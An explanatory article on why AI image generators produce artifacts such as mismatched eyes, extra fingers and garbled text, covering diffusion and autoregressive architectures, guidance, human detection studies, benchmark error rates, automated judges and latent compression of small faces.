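# Why AI image generators get faces, lighting, symmetry and text wrong

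## How an image generator turns a prompt into a picture

An AI image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description (the prompt) or from another picture. Image generators came into wide use in 2022, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with that company's products alone. From the start, these pictures have contained errors that would not appear in a photograph of a real scene, which researchers call artifacts. For example, the two eyes of a face may not match, a hand may have six fingers, a face may be more regular than any real person's, a shadow may fall towards the lamp, or the letters on a shop sign may not form words. Many of these errors have become rare in the leading models of 2026, so error counts from 2022 are a poor guide to models released in autumn 2026.

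Researchers mostly trace an artifact to one part of the generator or one feature of its training. The central part of most recent generators is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. Two other networks work with it. One handles the prompt and the other handles the pixels.

### From prompt to pixels

Given the prompt "a woman reading a sign at sunset", an image generator first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network called the text encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The numbers depend on the neighbouring words, so "sign" gets a different vector here than in "a minus sign". Some text encoders learned their vectors by matching pictures to captions. For its 2022 Imagen model, Google instead used a large language model trained only on text and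 left it unchanged. Either way, the encoder outputs only a list of vectors. If those vectors don't record how a word is spelled, later parts of the generator can't recover the spelling from them.

The denoiser is the neural network that produces the picture, starting from a grid of numbers that is pure random noise. In each round, it takes in the grid, a number for how noisy the grid currently is, and the vectors from the text encoder, and it estimates the noise in every cell. Simple arithmetic then subtracts part of the estimated noise, and the slightly cleaner grid goes back into the same network. This typically takes twenty to fifty rounds. The early rounds determine large features, such as a bright band of sky behind a dark upright shape, and the late rounds determine fine details such as eyelashes and lettering. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb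 and Ganguli, 2025) reports this coarse-to-fine order in small trained models.

In most generators the grid is a latent, a compressed version of the picture that contains far fewer numbers than the pixels would. The last network, the autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent and a decoder that expands a latent into an image. Generating a new picture requires only the decoder, which turns the finished latent of the woman and her sign into pixels. The encoder is used during training and when a user uploads a photograph to edit. Some diffusion models, including Imagen, have no autoencoder and remove noise from pixels directly, starting with a small picture and enlarging it in stages.

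### What the denoiser learns

Training runs the process the other way round. It starts from a real picture with a caption, adds a known amount of noise, and tests whether the network can tell what was added. In symbols, with x₀ for the clean picture or its latent and ε for a grid of random numbers from a bell curve, the noisy version at step t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The developers set the values of ᾱₜ in advance. As t grows, ᾱₜ falls from 1, where the picture is intact, to 0, where only noise remains. At ᾱₜ = 0.25, for instance, the picture has weight 0.5 in the mixture and the noise has weight 0.87. The squares of the two weights always add to 1, which keeps the overall spread of the numbers about constant while the picture fades.

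The denoiser receives xₜ, the step t and the caption vectors c, and returns its own estimate of the noise, ε̂(xₜ, t, c). Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity small on average, over all the pictures, noise levels and random draws:

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between matching cells in the two grids, and this sum is the whole objective.

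An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because the first formula can be solved for x₀:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

A common method generates the image in repeated steps. Each step computes x̂₀, the estimate of the clean image, and mixes it with the estimated noise again, in the proportions for a slightly lower noise level.

Because it is trained to minimise squared error, the denoiser learns to predict the average of what might lie under the noise, given the caption. When the noise is nearly total, thousands of pictures of women and signs are compatible with its input, and the best estimate corresponds to a blurred mean of them all. As the noise decreases, fewer pictures remain compatible and the mean sharpens. The objective has no term for anatomy, optics or spelling, so the network learns these only so far as they reduce the error. Every cell of the grid counts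 equally towards that error, whether it holds empty sky or the pupil of an eye.

Several newer diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 (both 2024), are trained on a straight-line mix of picture and noise, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, to predict the difference between the two. The point about averages applies equally to them.

### Why a perfect denoiser could only copy

Artifacts do not come from stopping training too early, and a denoiser that met its objective perfectly would not draw perfect new pictures. Kamb and Ganguli explain why in full, although others had established the result before them.

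A training set is a finite list of pictures x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. For such a list nobody needs a neural network to find the best possible denoiser, because there is a formula for it. Leaving captions aside, the ideal estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of the training pictures,

x̂₀ = Σᵢ Wᵢ · xᵢ, with Wᵢ proportional to exp( −‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ · xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ) )

The weight Wᵢ is the probability that the noisy grid began as training picture i. It is large when the grid is close to a faded copy of that picture and small otherwise.

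Suppose the training set contains two "pictures" of a single pixel each, with the values +1 and −1, and that partway through generation the pixel stands at 0.3. At a high noise level, ᾱₜ = 0.25, the formula gives +1 a weight of 60% and −1 a weight of 40%. If the noise falls to ᾱₜ = 0.81 and the pixel stays at 0.3, the weights become 94% and 6%. At ᾱₜ = 0.99 the second weight is practically zero. In a real run the pixel also moves. Each step brings it closer to the favoured picture, which raises that picture's weight and strengthens the next pull. Kamb and Ganguli describe this as a positive feedback, and it ends with the sample exactly on one training picture. The outcome is the same with millions of pixels.

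A denoiser that learned its objective perfectly would therefore only reproduce pictures from its training set. Adding captions doesn't solve this problem. Given a caption from the training set, the ideal output is a training picture with that caption, but the objective doesn't determine the output for a prompt that isn't in the set.

Real generators sometimes reproduce training pictures, but they mostly make new ones, so their denoisers must fall short of the training objective. This shortfall makes both originality and artifacts possible, but a picture can be original without having artifacts. A perfect model of all the photographs anyone could take, rather than the finite number in a training set, would make pictures that were both new and free of error. But the training objective does not single out that model, so which new pictures a generator makes, and how sensible they are, depends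 on how its network fails to memorize.

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser when the only restriction was that shifting its input must shift its output by the same amount. It could produce only shifted copies of training pictures. The results were much more varied when they restricted each part of the image to information from its own surroundings. They also connect this second restriction to wrong numbers of limbs. How strongly it applies to a denoiser depends on how the network is built.

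### Convolutional networks and transformers

Early diffusion models used convolutional networks as denoisers. A convolution slides a small filter, often three cells by three, over the grid and computes each output cell from the input cells beneath the filter. The network applies the same filter across the whole picture, so it can use a pattern learned in one part in any other. One layer connects only immediate neighbours. Stacking layers widens the area that can influence a given cell (the receptive field), though distant cells still tend to have only a weak influence.

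The usual convolutional denoiser is a U-Net. It shrinks the grid in several stages, processes it at each size, and enlarges it again. Direct connections carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. On the smallest grid, a three-by-three filter spans a large part of the picture, which lets a U-Net capture some of the overall layout. The fine detail depends much more on local information. Two regions whose receptive fields do not overlap cannot affect each other within a single step, so any coordination between them must come from what earlier steps left in the grid. This tendency to determine each region from nearby pixels alone is called locality.

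A transformer has no built-in preference for neighbours. It cuts the latent into small patches, treats each patch as a token, and relates the tokens through attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Each token contributes one row to each of three tables. Its row in Q (the query) encodes what information would be useful to it, its row in K (the key) encodes what information it can supply, and its row in V (the value) holds the content. Multiplying Q by K scores every pair of tokens, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and each token then receives a mix of all the values according to those weights. The length of a query row, d, is used only to keep the scores in a reasonable range. The patch with the woman's left eye can draw on the patch with her right eye as easily as on the cheek next to it. This takes a lot of computation, because a latent of 64 by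 64 cells in patches of two by two gives 1,024 tokens and over a million pairs to score in every attention layer and at every step.

The difference between U-Nets and transformers is a matter of degree. Many U-Nets, including the one in the original Stable Diffusion, contain attention layers alongside their convolutions. The prompt usually enters a U-Net through attention too, with the queries computed from the picture and the keys and values from the text vectors. Attention allows a model to compare distant parts of a picture but doesn't ensure that it will. A transformer still has to learn from its training pictures that eyes come in matching pairs, and learning this reduces the squared error only slightly.

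### Guidance

A denoiser used exactly as trained tends to produce pictures that follow the prompt loosely. The sign may be missing, or the sunset may be a grey afternoon. Nearly all diffusion generators therefore apply a correction during sampling. During training, the developers blank out the caption for perhaps one example in ten, so that the same network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation it then makes both estimates, and the sampler combines them:

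ε̂_guided = ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅) + w · [ ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅) ]

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty prompt. The bracketed term is the change in the estimate due to the prompt, and the guidance strength w multiplies it. With w = 1, the formula returns the ordinary estimate. Users of the original Stable Diffusion commonly set w to 7.5. If the estimate for some cell is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, guidance at that strength gives 0.95, far above both of the network's own estimates.

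This deliberate overshoot makes the sign appear and the sky turn orange, but the sampler no longer follows the distribution of pictures that training aimed at. Roughly speaking, w acts as an exponent on the probability that a picture fits the prompt, which favours the most typical examples of "woman" and "sunset" over unusual ones. The pictures become less varied, and at high values of w their colours become garish. Some later models, such as the openly available "dev" version of FLUX.1, are trained to reproduce the effect of guidance with only one estimate per step. Many developers add preference tuning, further training that rewards pictures people rate highly, which also pushes the model towards popular results.

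### Generators built on language models

A second family of generators makes pictures the way a language model writes text. A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, appends the prediction and repeats, which is called autoregressive generation. To generate a picture this way, a model needs tokens that represent pieces of one.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes one such system in detail. Its tokenizer, a type of autoencoder, divides a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each square by one token, an entry from a fixed codebook of 196,560 vectors. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Nvidia made the generator by further training one of its language models, Nemotron 3 Nano, to handle prompts, reference pictures and new pictures as a single sequence of tokens. Given "a woman reading a sign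 at sunset", the generator predicts image tokens one after another, each based on the prompt and all the image tokens so far. The tokenizer's decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels.

A diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, so a poor start can still improve. A plain autoregressive generator never changes a token once it has chosen it, so later tokens have to fit around the earlier ones. Its advantage is that the network that draws the sign may already have learned a lot about words. The memorization argument also applies here, because a perfect next-token predictor on a finite set of captioned pictures would only reproduce that set.

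The Nvidia work also shows how much a finished product can differ from the generator inside it. In Nvidia's system, a language model plans the picture, the generator produces up to four candidates by default, and another model compares them with the request and keeps the best. The surrounding system raised the score on GenEval2, a test of how fully pictures match their prompts, from 31.71 to 52.56 without changing the generator. If a commercial service uses similar steps, the artifacts in its pictures are those that remain after them.

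The public knows much less about the most widely used systems. OpenAI's GPT Image series began in March 2025 with the image generation of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes it as an autoregressive model embedded in ChatGPT and contrasts it with the earlier DALL·E series, which used diffusion from the second version on. The addendum does not explain how tokens become pixels. One hint is a sample prompt OpenAI published, which asks for a photograph of a whiteboard diagram in which tokens go into a transformer, the result goes into a diffusion stage, and pixels come out. The newsletter Interconnects reported a similar design as the best outside guess, with an autoregressive model producing a first draft and a diffusion model finishing it. Because the design was uncertain, *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a benchmark study of GPT-4o's pictures,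 proposed a classifier to infer the type of decoder from the images.

OpenAI has disclosed even less about its later models. When it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 (the underlying model is GPT Image 2), it declined to say what kind of model this was, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports that Boyuan Chen, the research lead, said the architecture had been "revamped from scratch" but would not say whether it was diffusion or autoregressive. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, mentions a new thinking mode, which adds reasoning and web search before the drawing, but does not describe the architecture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists the broad sources of the training data (the public internet, material from partners, and material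 from users and human trainers) but does not describe the model's design either. The 2025 description covers only the first model in the series, and extending it to the later ones is guesswork. Explanations based on a generator's inner workings come almost entirely from experiments on open models, and apply to closed ones only by analogy.

### From GANs to the releases of autumn 2026

Before diffusion, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two networks. One turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass, and the other receives real and generated pictures and estimates which are real. They train against each other until the second can no longer reliably tell the pictures apart, or until training breaks down, which happens quite often in practice. Nvidia's StyleGAN models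 made GANs famous for photographic portraits of people who do not exist. These models had no prompt, denoiser or guidance, so an artifact in a StyleGAN face needs its own explanation even if it resembles one from a diffusion model.

The newest models below came out in quick succession. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) advertised more natural lighting and richer textures, and version 2.6 followed eight weeks later. Google's Nano Banana 2 is also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Neowin, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*), and published results may use either name.

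| Date | Model and developer | Kind of generator, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First GAN (Goodfellow and colleagues) | GAN |
| 2018–2019 | StyleGAN, StyleGAN2 (Nvidia) | GAN, without prompts |
| 2020 | Denoising diffusion probabilistic models (Ho and colleagues) | Diffusion on pixels, U-Net |
| January 2021 | DALL·E (OpenAI) | Autoregressive transformer |
| April 2022 | DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | Diffusion |
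| May–June 2022 | Imagen and Parti (Google) | Imagen: diffusion on pixels; Parti: autoregressive |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | Diffusion on latents, U-Net |
| September 2023 | DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | Diffusion |
| 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 (Stability AI), FLUX.1 (Black Forest Labs) | Diffusion on latents, transformer |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation, later GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | Autoregressive; decoder undisclosed |
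| 2025 | Nano Banana (Google) | Part of the Gemini family |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | Successor to GPT Image 1 |
| Early 2026 | Nano Banana 2 (Google) | Part of the Gemini family |
| April 2026 | GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | Undisclosed |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5, in Flare and Sunburst versions (OpenAI) | No architecture in the system card |
| November 2026 | GPT Image 2.6, in Flare and Sunburst versions (OpenAI) | Successor to GPT Image 2.5 |
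| November 2026 | Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B (Nvidia) | Autoregressive, documented |

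## Which errors appear, and how often

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) sort the visible errors of diffusion models into five categories. They drew up a first list from earlier research, online forums and press guides to spotting fakes, then revised it while generating more than 3,000 images and testing a selection on the public. The examples in the table come from Stable Diffusion and Adobe's Firefly.

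| Category | Example | Hard-to-spot images with such an error | Viewers' comments that mention one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | A woman in a group has a far too long neck | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | A woman's skin looks like wax | 39% | 30% |
| Functional | The strings of a guitar hang loose | 59% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows in one scene fall in inconsistent directions | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Ukrainian soldiers wear white shirts and hats that are not usually part of the uniform | 6% | 4% |

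The categories are based on what a viewer sees, which may not match what went wrong inside the generator. Extra fingers and mismatched eyes are both anatomical errors, while a face that looks too perfect is a stylistic one. A misspelled sign counts as functional, in the same row as the guitar. The sociocultural category fits least well, because a camera could photograph people in bathing suits at a funeral, so an image like that may contain no artifact in the strict sense.

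For the first column of percentages, the researchers labelled 218 generated images that more than a fifth of viewers had taken for real. One image can count in several rows. The second column covers 34,675 comments in which viewers explained why they thought an image was generated, sorted by theme using GPT-3.5. Viewers wrote mostly about bodies, while the most common labelled errors were in objects and clothing. Some of that gap comes from the method, because the comments cover images with obviously bad hands, which the labelled set leaves out.

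### How often people recognise a generated image

Kamali and colleagues collected 149 real photographs and prompted three generators for similar scenes. They kept 450 results that did not look artificial at first glance: 207 from Midjourney, 133 from Firefly and 110 from Stable Diffusion. Visitors to a public website judged one image at a time as real or generated, and learned the right answer after each. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 people gave 749,828 judgements. These cover 1,083 images because the researchers swapped some during the experiment and later added a second set. The main phase produced 539,749 of the judgements, on the 599 images described here.

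In the main phase, people recognised generated images 76% of the time and real photographs 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Both averages leave out images that more than 90% of viewers got right, nearly all of which were generated. About two thirds of viewers mistook the most convincing generated image for a real photograph, while only 1% mistook the least convincing one.

People judged generated portraits correctly 72.7% of the time, the lowest rate for any type of scene. The rate was 73.4% for candid groups, 76.2% for posed groups and 77.2% for full-body pictures of one person. Kamali and colleagues conclude that detection gets easier as scenes get more complex, but candid groups are the most complex scenes and were almost as hard as portraits. The hardest tenth of images fits their conclusion better, since it included 16% of the generated portraits but only 3% of the posed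 groups. Portraits usually have a blurred background and a simple pose, which leave less room for visible errors. Real portraits are also often retouched, which makes them look more like generated ones. The comparison between scenes is partly a comparison between models, because Stable Diffusion drew groups so badly that three quarters of its images in the experiment were portraits.

The type of artifact made little difference to average accuracy. Among the 218 labelled images, people correctly judged 65.0% of those with an anatomical error, 64.9% of those with a stylistic one and 64.1% of those with a functional one. All three figures are below the overall 76% because the labelled set leaves out the easy images. However, 32.8% of the images with functional errors had accuracies between 40% and 60%, close to guessing, compared with about 22% for the other two types.

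After a visitor's first five images, the website varied the display time at random. Accuracy on generated images rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five, 80% at ten and 82% at twenty. Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77%, but then stopped improving. This would make sense if people use the extra time to find errors, since real photographs have none. Unlimited time improved accuracy most for images with functional errors, such as a badly strung tennis racket (18%, against 11% for anatomical and stylistic errors).

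The researchers also measured how hand-picking images had affected their results. They took 39 of their prompts, generated at least eleven new images from each, and showed all 482 to the public without picking the best. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. For the pictures that had originally fooled the most people, the gap between the original and new images was 31 percentage points. Some of that gap is expected, because most repeats of a prompt will be less deceptive than an image chosen for being unusually deceptive. Pictures that circulate online have usually been selected in a similar way, so they give too good an impression of a generator's typical output.

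These percentages measure how well people detect generated images, not how often the images contain errors. People judged a quarter of the real photographs to be generated, although those contained no generator errors. Only 54% of judgements were correct for a generated picture with an asymmetrical racket and glitches in the pattern on a shirt. A detection rate can also fall because errors have become smaller, even if there are just as many of them. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, cites work by Högemann and colleagues in which detection dropped substantially for more advanced models, but the drop alone isn't enough to tell whether those models made fewer errors or smaller ones.

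The experiment tested the models of 2024: Midjourney 5 and 6, Firefly Image 2, and customised versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The 76% figure should not be applied to newer models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares images that leading models, from DALL·E 2 in 2022 to Google's Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, produced from the same prompt about a lecture on cell division. The images become much more realistic over that period.

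### Error rates on difficult prompts

To get an error rate, someone has to check each image for a defined fault. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) did this in *FineGRAIN* for five open models released in 2023 and 2024. They derived 27 types of failure from users' complaints and wrote 25 to 30 prompts to provoke each type. A person then marked whether each image showed the failure its prompt targeted. The table gives the percentage of successes for some of these types.

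| What the prompt tests | FLUX.1 dev | SD 3.5 | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right colour on the right object | 93 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Anatomy of people in motion | 79 | 48 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| Limbs and torso | 53 | 33 | 27 | 7 | 27 |
| Physics | 43 | 17 | 23 | 27 | 17 |
| Perspective | 33 | 23 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Short text | 64 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| Opposite of a normal relation | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
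| Long text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 27 types | 51 | 40 | 31 | 24 | 21 |

With so few prompts per type, one image moves a score by three or four points, so small differences between models mean little. The scores of zero are still reliable. No model got any of the counting prompts right, including one that asked for exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a plate.

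Still, a score of zero depends partly on the choice of prompts. Hayes and colleagues varied the difficulty in separate tests. FLUX succeeded on 66% of prompts with one object, 10% with two and 3% with three. For text, the five models' average success rate fell from 52% for three tokens to 14% for ten and 0% for fifty. A benchmark designer could have reported almost any error rate between about 50% and 100% for the same models by changing the length of the text.

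Tests built by different people roughly agree on how often FLUX gets human bodies wrong, which is reassuring. In FineGRAIN, FLUX failed on 47% of the prompts about limbs and torsos, though on only 21% of those about people in motion. In *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026), eleven raters saw anatomical errors in 45.2% of FLUX's images. *Diagnose-to-Generate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a structural defect in 54% of FLUX's images of people. The tests agree less on SDXL, which failed on 73% of the limb and torso prompts in FineGRAIN, while the eleven raters saw anatomical errors in 97.5% of its images.

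Li and colleagues used 800 prompts that require the difficult body part or object to stay visible, so a model can't pass by hiding the hands. GPT Image 1, OpenAI's model from 2025, produced defect-free images for 45% of the prompts about people, 49% of those about animals, 82% of those about interactions and 91% of those about complex objects. FLUX showed nearly the same pattern. Both models did only slightly better on animals than on people, which suggests that jointed bodies with a fixed number of parts are difficult in general, and that the trouble isn't peculiar to human hands or to viewers being fussy about other humans.

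*When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most careful human inspection of recent models. The researchers took stock photographs of people, hands, objects and scenes and turned each into a prompt with several entities, spatial relations and physical contact. They gave a third of the prompts to each of Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX.1 dev, using the versions available in late 2025. Twenty-nine participants each spent about ten hours inspecting the 600 resulting images, clicking on every defect they noticed and choosing a reason for it. The researchers excluded six unreliable participants and counted an image as defect-free if most of the others reported no defects.

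By that standard, 154 of the 600 images were free of defects. These included 136 of the roughly 300 images of objects or scenes (about 45%), but only 18 of the roughly 300 images of people or hands (about 6%). The models also failed in different ways. Imagen had the most defect-free images, nearly 70, but about half of its output drew complaints about the picture as a whole, often because it looked like computer graphics. Midjourney's images looked more like photographs but had more local mistakes. FLUX did poorly on everything except objects.

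In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had three people rate each image from 14 models for visual flaws, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (poor) to 1 (excellent). For images made from a text prompt, GPT Image 1 scored 0.92, Alibaba's Qwen-Image 0.85 and SDXL 0.61. Photographs and artworks were mostly free of distortions, while flaws were concentrated in pictures full of text, such as screenshots. GPT Image 1's score can be consistent with the test by Li and colleagues, in which more than half of the people it drew had defects, because the prompts and scoring differ. ImagenWorld includes plenty of pictures without a difficult body in them. A sixth finger makes the whole image a failure for Li and colleagues, while an ImagenWorld rater might take off one point on the original scale. Li and colleagues' result is more useful for someone who needs a faultless picture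 of a pianist, and the ImagenWorld score for someone who wants to know what a typical picture looks like.

In *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026), annotators marked 27,507 distortions in 6,025 images from more than 20 models, including SDXL and Midjourney. Hands made up 46.8% of the distortions and faces 15.7%. These are shares of the errors found, so they depend on how many of the images contained hands or faces.

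### Judges that miss small errors

Checking images by hand is slow, so many benchmarks use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. Hayes and colleagues built a judge of this kind, in which one model answers a question written for the type of failure ("How many dogs are in this image?") and a second compares the answer with the prompt. The judge agreed with their human labels 67.4% of the time. VQAScore, an established measure of how well an image matches its prompt, agreed 57.7% of the time once its scores were converted to yes or no. Both rates are low, since random yes-or-no guesses would agree about half the time.

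The new judge did nearly as well as people on counting and long text, but disagreed with them more than half the time on surreal scenes. Vision-language models often missed distorted anatomy or explained it as an optical illusion. They were also more likely to approve an image when given the prompt, presumably because the prompt set their expectations.

AI judges probably miss defects partly because the defects are small. In the test images that Li and colleagues used to evaluate judges, the median defect covered an area of about 35 by 35 pixels. GPT-4.1 caught 34% of the errors in human anatomy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 50%. In ImagenWorld, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its ratings of whether an image followed its prompt matched human ratings well, but it was too lenient about visual flaws.

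The reported failure rate can vary greatly with the choice of judge. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompts that contain a negation, compares several automatic judges with people on the same 600 images. People accepted 34.3% of the images, the best general-purpose judge accepted 33.5%, and another, mPLUG, accepted 8.8%. With mPLUG as judge, the reported failure rate would have been 91% instead of 66%. The best judge accepted 32 images that people had rejected and rejected 37 that people had accepted, so its total was close to the human one because these errors nearly cancelled out. It can therefore be used to rank models, but it is a poor way to find the faulty images.

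Automated judges also go out of date. *TerraVis* (2026) examines RAHF, a scorer trained to detect artifacts in older images. RAHF gave a GPT Image 1.5 picture of wolves in a forest 0.29 out of 1 for plausibility, although human raters had given the picture full marks. Scores like this could make generators appear to be getting worse when they are getting better. Human judgments are the usual standard, but they have limits too. In *NumBench* (2026), three annotators counted the objects in each of 14,400 images, and they agreed less when an image contained more than about 50 objects.

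### Concepts that appear too rarely or too often

All the counts so far depend on someone deciding beforehand which errors to look for. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, the web collection used to train all four of their generators, and generated a new image from each caption. They then compared the real and generated sets concept by concept.

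The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, which is a different tool from the autoencoder inside a generator. An existing vision network, DINOv2, first turns an image into a list of numbers. The sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 32,000, and many entries turn out to correspond to something recognisable, such as a palm tree. How strongly an image activates an entry indicates how much of that concept it contains. For each concept k, the researchers compute

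δ(k) = σ( average activation of k in generated images − average activation of k in real images )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A concept that is equally strong in both sets gets 0.5. Below 0.1 the researchers call it suppressed, and above 0.9 exaggerated.

The four models were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, all now old. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas of documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and the shadow under an animal, which the generators drew almost solid black, though it varies in real photographs. Suppression was more common than exaggeration in every model. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar blind spots (a correlation of 0.82), while Stable Diffusion 1.5 had much less in common with PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). All four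 models suppressed the white areas of documents, but only Kandinsky tended to leave out pans. Some gaps therefore seem to come from the shared data and others from the individual model.

Bohacek and colleagues also found larger discrepancies for concepts that are rare in real images. This is the most useful result for explaining errors because it suggests the training data as a cause. However, it is only a correlation, and chance affects the scores for rare concepts most because 10,000 images contain few examples of them. The method also measures whether a concept is present and how strongly, not whether the generator drew it correctly. A hand with six fingers may activate the entry for "hand" as strongly as a normal hand does.

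### What the newest models still get wrong

Since 2024, image generators have improved most clearly at putting what was requested into the picture. Four of the five models in FineGRAIN already made few errors in matching colours to objects, and the best systems have now caught up on counting. *LogicVal* (2026), which tests logical requirements using human verdicts, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Image (also called Nano Banana Pro) got perfect scores on most of its prompt types about objects and plain counts. *GenOlympiad* (2026) describes a prompt for a still life with exactly eight objects in eight relations, such as a pink eraser inside a white bowl in front of a red cup. GPT Image 2 drew it correctly, but ByteDance's Seedream did not. This is only one prompt, though it is much harder than the apples and bananas example.

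Ratings in ImagenWorld suggest that obvious distortions have also become uncommon in ordinary photographic scenes. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) collected images with conspicuous defects for its benchmark and got the fewest from Google's Imagen 4. Errors are still common in complicated pictures of people, where the study by Hu and colleagues found only 18 clean images. Those anatomical counts stop at models from 2025, however, and the releases of autumn 2026 may have different rates.

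Requirements that depend on a relation between objects are still hard for image generators. In LogicVal, the two leading models did worst on prompts of the form "every cup beside a book is red", where the layout determines which cups must be red. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 0.2 on these prompts and GPT Image 2 scored 0. When asked for two groups of equal size, GPT Image 2 scored 0.2 and Gemini scored 1.0. The published scores are multiples of 0.2, so each is probably based on very few images.

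Image generators often get the relative sizes of objects wrong. *GenScale* (2026) tests whether objects in the same picture have believable relative sizes. In one of its settings, the sizes were plausible in 52.8% of the pairs drawn by GPT Image 2 and 47.8% of those drawn by Nano Banana 2. Results also depend on the setting. Qwen-Image 2512 scored 53.1% in one and 27.0% in another.

Garbled text and bad geometry persist even in the leading models. They were the two most common visible flaws in all the models covered by *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro Image had 16 cases of garbled text and 12 of faulty geometry, while Tencent's Hunyuan 3.0 had 29 and 27. When the two leading models, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, failed to follow the prompt, it was still usually because they drew the wrong number of objects.

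## Small faces, eyes and teeth: detail lost in compression

A generator that draws a flawless close-up portrait may still draw a crowd whose faces have dark smudges for eyes and a white strip for teeth. Much of the difference comes from the size of the faces. Most generators work in a compressed version of the image, called a latent, where a small face takes up only a few cells, and those cells count for very little in training.

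### How many numbers a face gets

The autoencoder's encoder usually halves a picture's width and height three times, so each block of 8 by 8 pixels becomes one cell, and a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 cells. A face 64 pixels across, as someone's might be in the back row of a group photograph, covers 8 by 8 cells. An eye in that face is about 13 pixels wide and 5 high, so the iris, the white and both eyelids together take up roughly the area of a single cell. Front teeth are three or four pixels wide, so one cell covers about two of them.

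Each cell holds one number per channel. The 64 pixels in a block have three colour values each, or 192 in total. The original Stable Diffusion and SDXL replace them with 4 numbers, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 with 16, and FLUX.2 with 32.

| | Pixel values | 4 channels | 16 channels | 32 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 192 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Face 64 pixels across | 12,288 | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
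| Face 640 pixels across | 1,228,800 | 25,600 | 102,400 | 204,800 |

A transformer denoiser usually groups the cells into two-by-two patches, each of which becomes one token. The small face then has 16 tokens, while the close-up has 1,600.

These counts make the loss look a little worse than it is. The encoder's filters overlap, so each cell also carries some information about its neighbours, and the decoder has learned what eyes and teeth usually look like. Developers train the two networks together to reproduce pictures, penalising differences in pixel values and in features extracted by a vision network. They usually add a GAN-style critic that penalises output unlike a photograph. The decoder therefore learns to fill in plausible detail where the latent has none. This works well for grass or gravel, because viewers rarely check individual blades or stones. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution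 Image Synthesis* (2020), an early paper on generating compressed pictures, found that landscapes tolerated stronger compression than faces, and suggests that people are more sensitive to errors in facial features than in textures.

### Putting real photographs through the autoencoder

One test separates the autoencoder's errors from the denoiser's. The experimenter uses the autoencoder to compress a real photograph and expand it again, then checks the face for damage. The test involves no prompt or denoiser, so any damage must come from the autoencoder. If real faces come out melted, generated ones will too, because the denoiser learns to imitate the latents of real pictures.

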